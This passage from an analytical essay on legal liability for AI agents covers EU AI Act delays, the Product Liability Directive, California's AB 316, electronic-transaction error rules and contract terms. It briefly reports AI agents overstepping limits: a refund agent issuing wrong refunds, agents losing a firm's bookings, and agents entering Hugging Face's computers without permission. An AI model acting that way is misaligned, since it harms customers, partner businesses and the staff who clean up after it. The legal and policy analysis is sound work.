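The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by the time of the update.

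| Rule | Annex III uses, such as credit | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Override and stop (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 on the wording, but probably 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 on the wording, but probably 2 August 2028 |
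| Explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 on the wording, but probably 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |

The uncertainty comes from how the Omnibus is drafted. It postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the first three duties in the table. The duties on incident reports and explanations are in the ninth chapter, which the Omnibus doesn't postpone, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to them. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for incident reporting.

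The later dates fit the rest of the law better. The rules that make a system high-risk don't yet apply. Under the Omnibus, the Act will also apply to operators of systems already in use before the new dates only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. It would be strange for the lender to owe explanations now and stop owing them in December 2027. A court could still take the general date literally, so a cautious lender would answer requests today.

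The same provision leaves a large gap. If the lender launches its agent in November 2027 and never changes the design significantly, the high-risk duties may never apply to it. Public authorities get no permanent exemption, but they have until August 2030 to comply. It isn't obvious whether replacing the model inside an agent counts as a significant change, and the answer could determine whether the duties apply.

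Deployers of any AI system, including the refund agent, must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf. The Omnibus softened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A retailer could meet it by training support staff in how the agent fails, but a general online course would probably be enough.

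The Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simpler form of quality management, and it extends the lower caps on fines to companies slightly above that size. One of its annexes includes "Agentic AI" as an example in a list of technologies that assessment bodies can apply to certify.

### Damage from defective AI products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harm even without proof that they were careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. "Products" now include software. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) lists AI systems and software that customers use online, but not open-source software supplied non-commercially. The directive treats an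 AI developer as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, 2024). According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable too.

Under the directive, a person can claim for death, injury and damage to property. The directive also covers destroyed or corrupted data, but only data "not used for professional purposes", according to a summary by the European Parliament. If an agent deletes somebody's family photographs, its maker may have to pay. The three months of bookings that PocketOS temporarily lost would fall outside the directive, as would a professor's lecture notes. So the directive excludes most of the data that operations staff have to restore.

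The directive's introduction also explains that lost data doesn't necessarily cause a financial loss if the victim can recover it free of charge, for example from a backup. This gives the maker a good reason to provide backups, but it doesn't help an engineer who spends a weekend restoring the data.

The refund agent caused no damage of these kinds. According to ActuIA, the seller's liability without fault doesn't extend to lost money, so a customer who wrongly missed out on $60 would have to rely on consumer or contract law. In cases the directive covers, a court can order the maker to disclose the evidence it holds, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Companies that keep a good action log will therefore defend themselves more easily, at least when the agent worked properly.

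The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a careless company caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including who should answer for an agent that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Hugging Face would have that problem, because the product rules offer little to someone harmed by a system that its maker hasn't yet put on the market.

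Lawmakers disagree about whether to try again to pass AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member arguing for new rules: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

### American rules on autonomy and error

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused it autonomously. A company there could not rely on an argument like the one Air Canada made about its chatbot.

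Under AB 316, the person suing still has to prove a case, such as negligence, because the law doesn't create a new right to compensation. The defendant may still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. A retailer could therefore argue that the model maker was partly at fault, but it couldn't blame the model itself. The law isn't limited to consumers, so a partner company could also use it.

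A partner may have trouble at an earlier stage. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost income after a gas leak near Los Angeles. A payment company whose only loss is 130 hours of staff time could face the same obstacle. Hugging Face might have other claims, because the agents entered its computers without permission.

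An older law deals directly with mistakes in automated deals. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, and every US state except New York has adopted it. It defines an "electronic agent" broadly enough to include both a simple ordering page and a modern AI agent. Suppose a shopper who wants one pair of shoes types 11, and the shop's software accepts the order without giving her a chance to check or correct it. She can cancel the effect of the order if she does three things:

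1. She promptly tells the shop about the error and that she didn't intend to place that order.
2. She takes reasonable steps to return the shoes, or follows the shop's reasonable instructions.
3. She hasn't used the shoes or otherwise benefited from them.

The shop can't remove this right in its terms. The rule encourages sensible design, because a shop can avoid the problem by showing a confirmation screen. But it protects an individual who makes a mistake when using somebody else's software. At least on a plain reading, it doesn't help a person whose own agent orders 11 pairs. It also wouldn't let the retailer cancel its agent's wrong refunds.

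Another, often overlooked part of the same section is more useful to partner companies. Two parties can agree on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one follows it, and the procedure would have revealed the error, that party can cancel the effect of the erroneous record. For example, a supplier and the retailer might agree to confirm any order for more than 1,000 boxes. If the retailer's agent then orders 4,000 instead of 400 and the retailer skips the confirmation, the supplier could withdraw from the order. The rule covers errors that arise in a transmission between the parties, so a court might have to decide whether an agent's bad judgement qualifies.

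Congress may go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in early December 2026, describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft is a long way from becoming law. Its rule would suit the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agents. In the refund case, it would place liability on the model maker, although the retailer chose the permissions and failed to check the decisions.

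### Voluntary frameworks and shared infrastructure

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, addresses agents much more specifically than any of these laws. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can reach before they deploy it, and treats the reversibility of the agent's actions as one factor in the risk. It also recommends that people approve significant steps, such as irreversible ones. Its other recommendations include technical controls, tests, training for the people who use agents, and a clear division of responsibility among an organisation's own teams and its suppliers.

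That is close to what the retailer needed. Requiring approval for irreversible steps would have held back the 550 emails. But the framework is voluntary, so a support worker or a partner company can't enforce it. It is probably most useful to them as a ready-made list to bring to a negotiation.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agent that would help people attribute its actions, shape how it deals with others, and detect and repair harm. One of these systems would link an agent to a person or company legally responsible for it, but Hugging Face had no such link to follow in July.

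A rollback would let people void or undo an agent's actions. Banks already do something similar when they cancel a fraudulent payment. A rollback that works between companies could help partners more than one inside a single company, because the company on the receiving end would take part. It would need rules about who may request it. If a buyer could undo any purchase by claiming that her agent had malfunctioned, sellers would bear the cost whenever buyers changed their minds. Someone would have to check the claim against a log that neither side could alter.

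### What the law gives staff and partner companies

These laws generally treat an organisation as a single unit. The AI Act requires the "deployer" to keep logs, but it doesn't require that the on-call engineer be able to open them. A company can comply fully even if its support staff have none of the information its deploying team has.

Employees have the clearest rights under the Act when they are overseers, who must have training, authority and support. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also inform the workers who will be "subject to" it and their representatives. This clearly covers a worker whose shifts an agent assigns, but it's doubtful that it covers one who only explains an agent's decisions to customers. That worker may get more from a collective agreement, which could require the employer to leave calls about the agent's decisions out of his targets and let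 him correct obvious mistakes.

Partner companies get even less from the AI Act. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. No comparable rule requires a deployer to give information to a company that its agent does business with, so the two companies have to arrange that themselves.

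### What contracts can add

The retailer and its payment company already have a contract, so they could add terms about agents without waiting for a legislature. These would cover most of what went wrong that night:

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Limits | The payment company holds any agent refunds above 50 a night until a named manager confirms them |
| Labels | Each instruction from an agent carries a mark saying so and a claim number |
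| Stopping | The retailer provides a phone number, answered day and night, for someone who can withdraw the agent's login |
| Notice | The retailer reports a suspected error within two hours, even if it doesn't know the cause |
| Evidence | The retailer supplies the log entries for a disputed payment within one working day, and keeps them for as long as a cardholder can dispute it |
| Clean-up | The retailer pays $15 for each refund that the payment company tries to recover, whoever was at fault |
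| Restarting | The agent sends no more refunds until the retailer has explained the correction |

The fixed price for clean-up is probably the most valuable term. If each refund takes 20 minutes to fix at $45 an hour, the work costs the payment company $15 per refund, or $6,000 for all 400. The term lets the company invoice the retailer for this work instead of having to prove that the retailer was careless and then persuade a court to award compensation for staff time. The retailer also knows in advance what a bad night would cost, so it can more easily justify paying for a nightly limit.

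The term needs an exception for damage that the payment company makes worse. If the retailer calls at 07:30 and the payment company could stop the refunds before noon but doesn't, it shouldn't earn $15 for chasing each one.

The retailer would also need matching terms with its own suppliers. It can't promise log entries within a day if the company that runs the model takes a week to provide them. Many supplier contracts instead leave the risk with the customer. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client. Contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability, so the deployer could owe its partners far more than it can recover from the supplier. In that case, it should give the agent less access or buy insurance, if it is available.

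A small partner may have to accept whatever terms a large deployer offers. Trade associations could help by writing standard terms, so that a restaurant doesn't have to negotiate with every company whose agents make bookings. A promise to pay for damage also depends on the company having the money. If a start-up's agent wipes a partner's records and the start-up has $10,000 in the bank, a promise to pay $500,000 won't help the partner much.

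No contract protects a business that an agent reaches by accident. A deploying company can at least publish an address where strangers can report what its agents have done, and make sure that somebody who can stop the agents reads the reports, even at the weekend. Many software companies already publish a similar contact for security flaws. A reporting address wouldn't compensate a company in Hugging Face's position, but it could help the company's staff find out within hours whose agents they were dealing with and ask for the logs before they started rebuilding.
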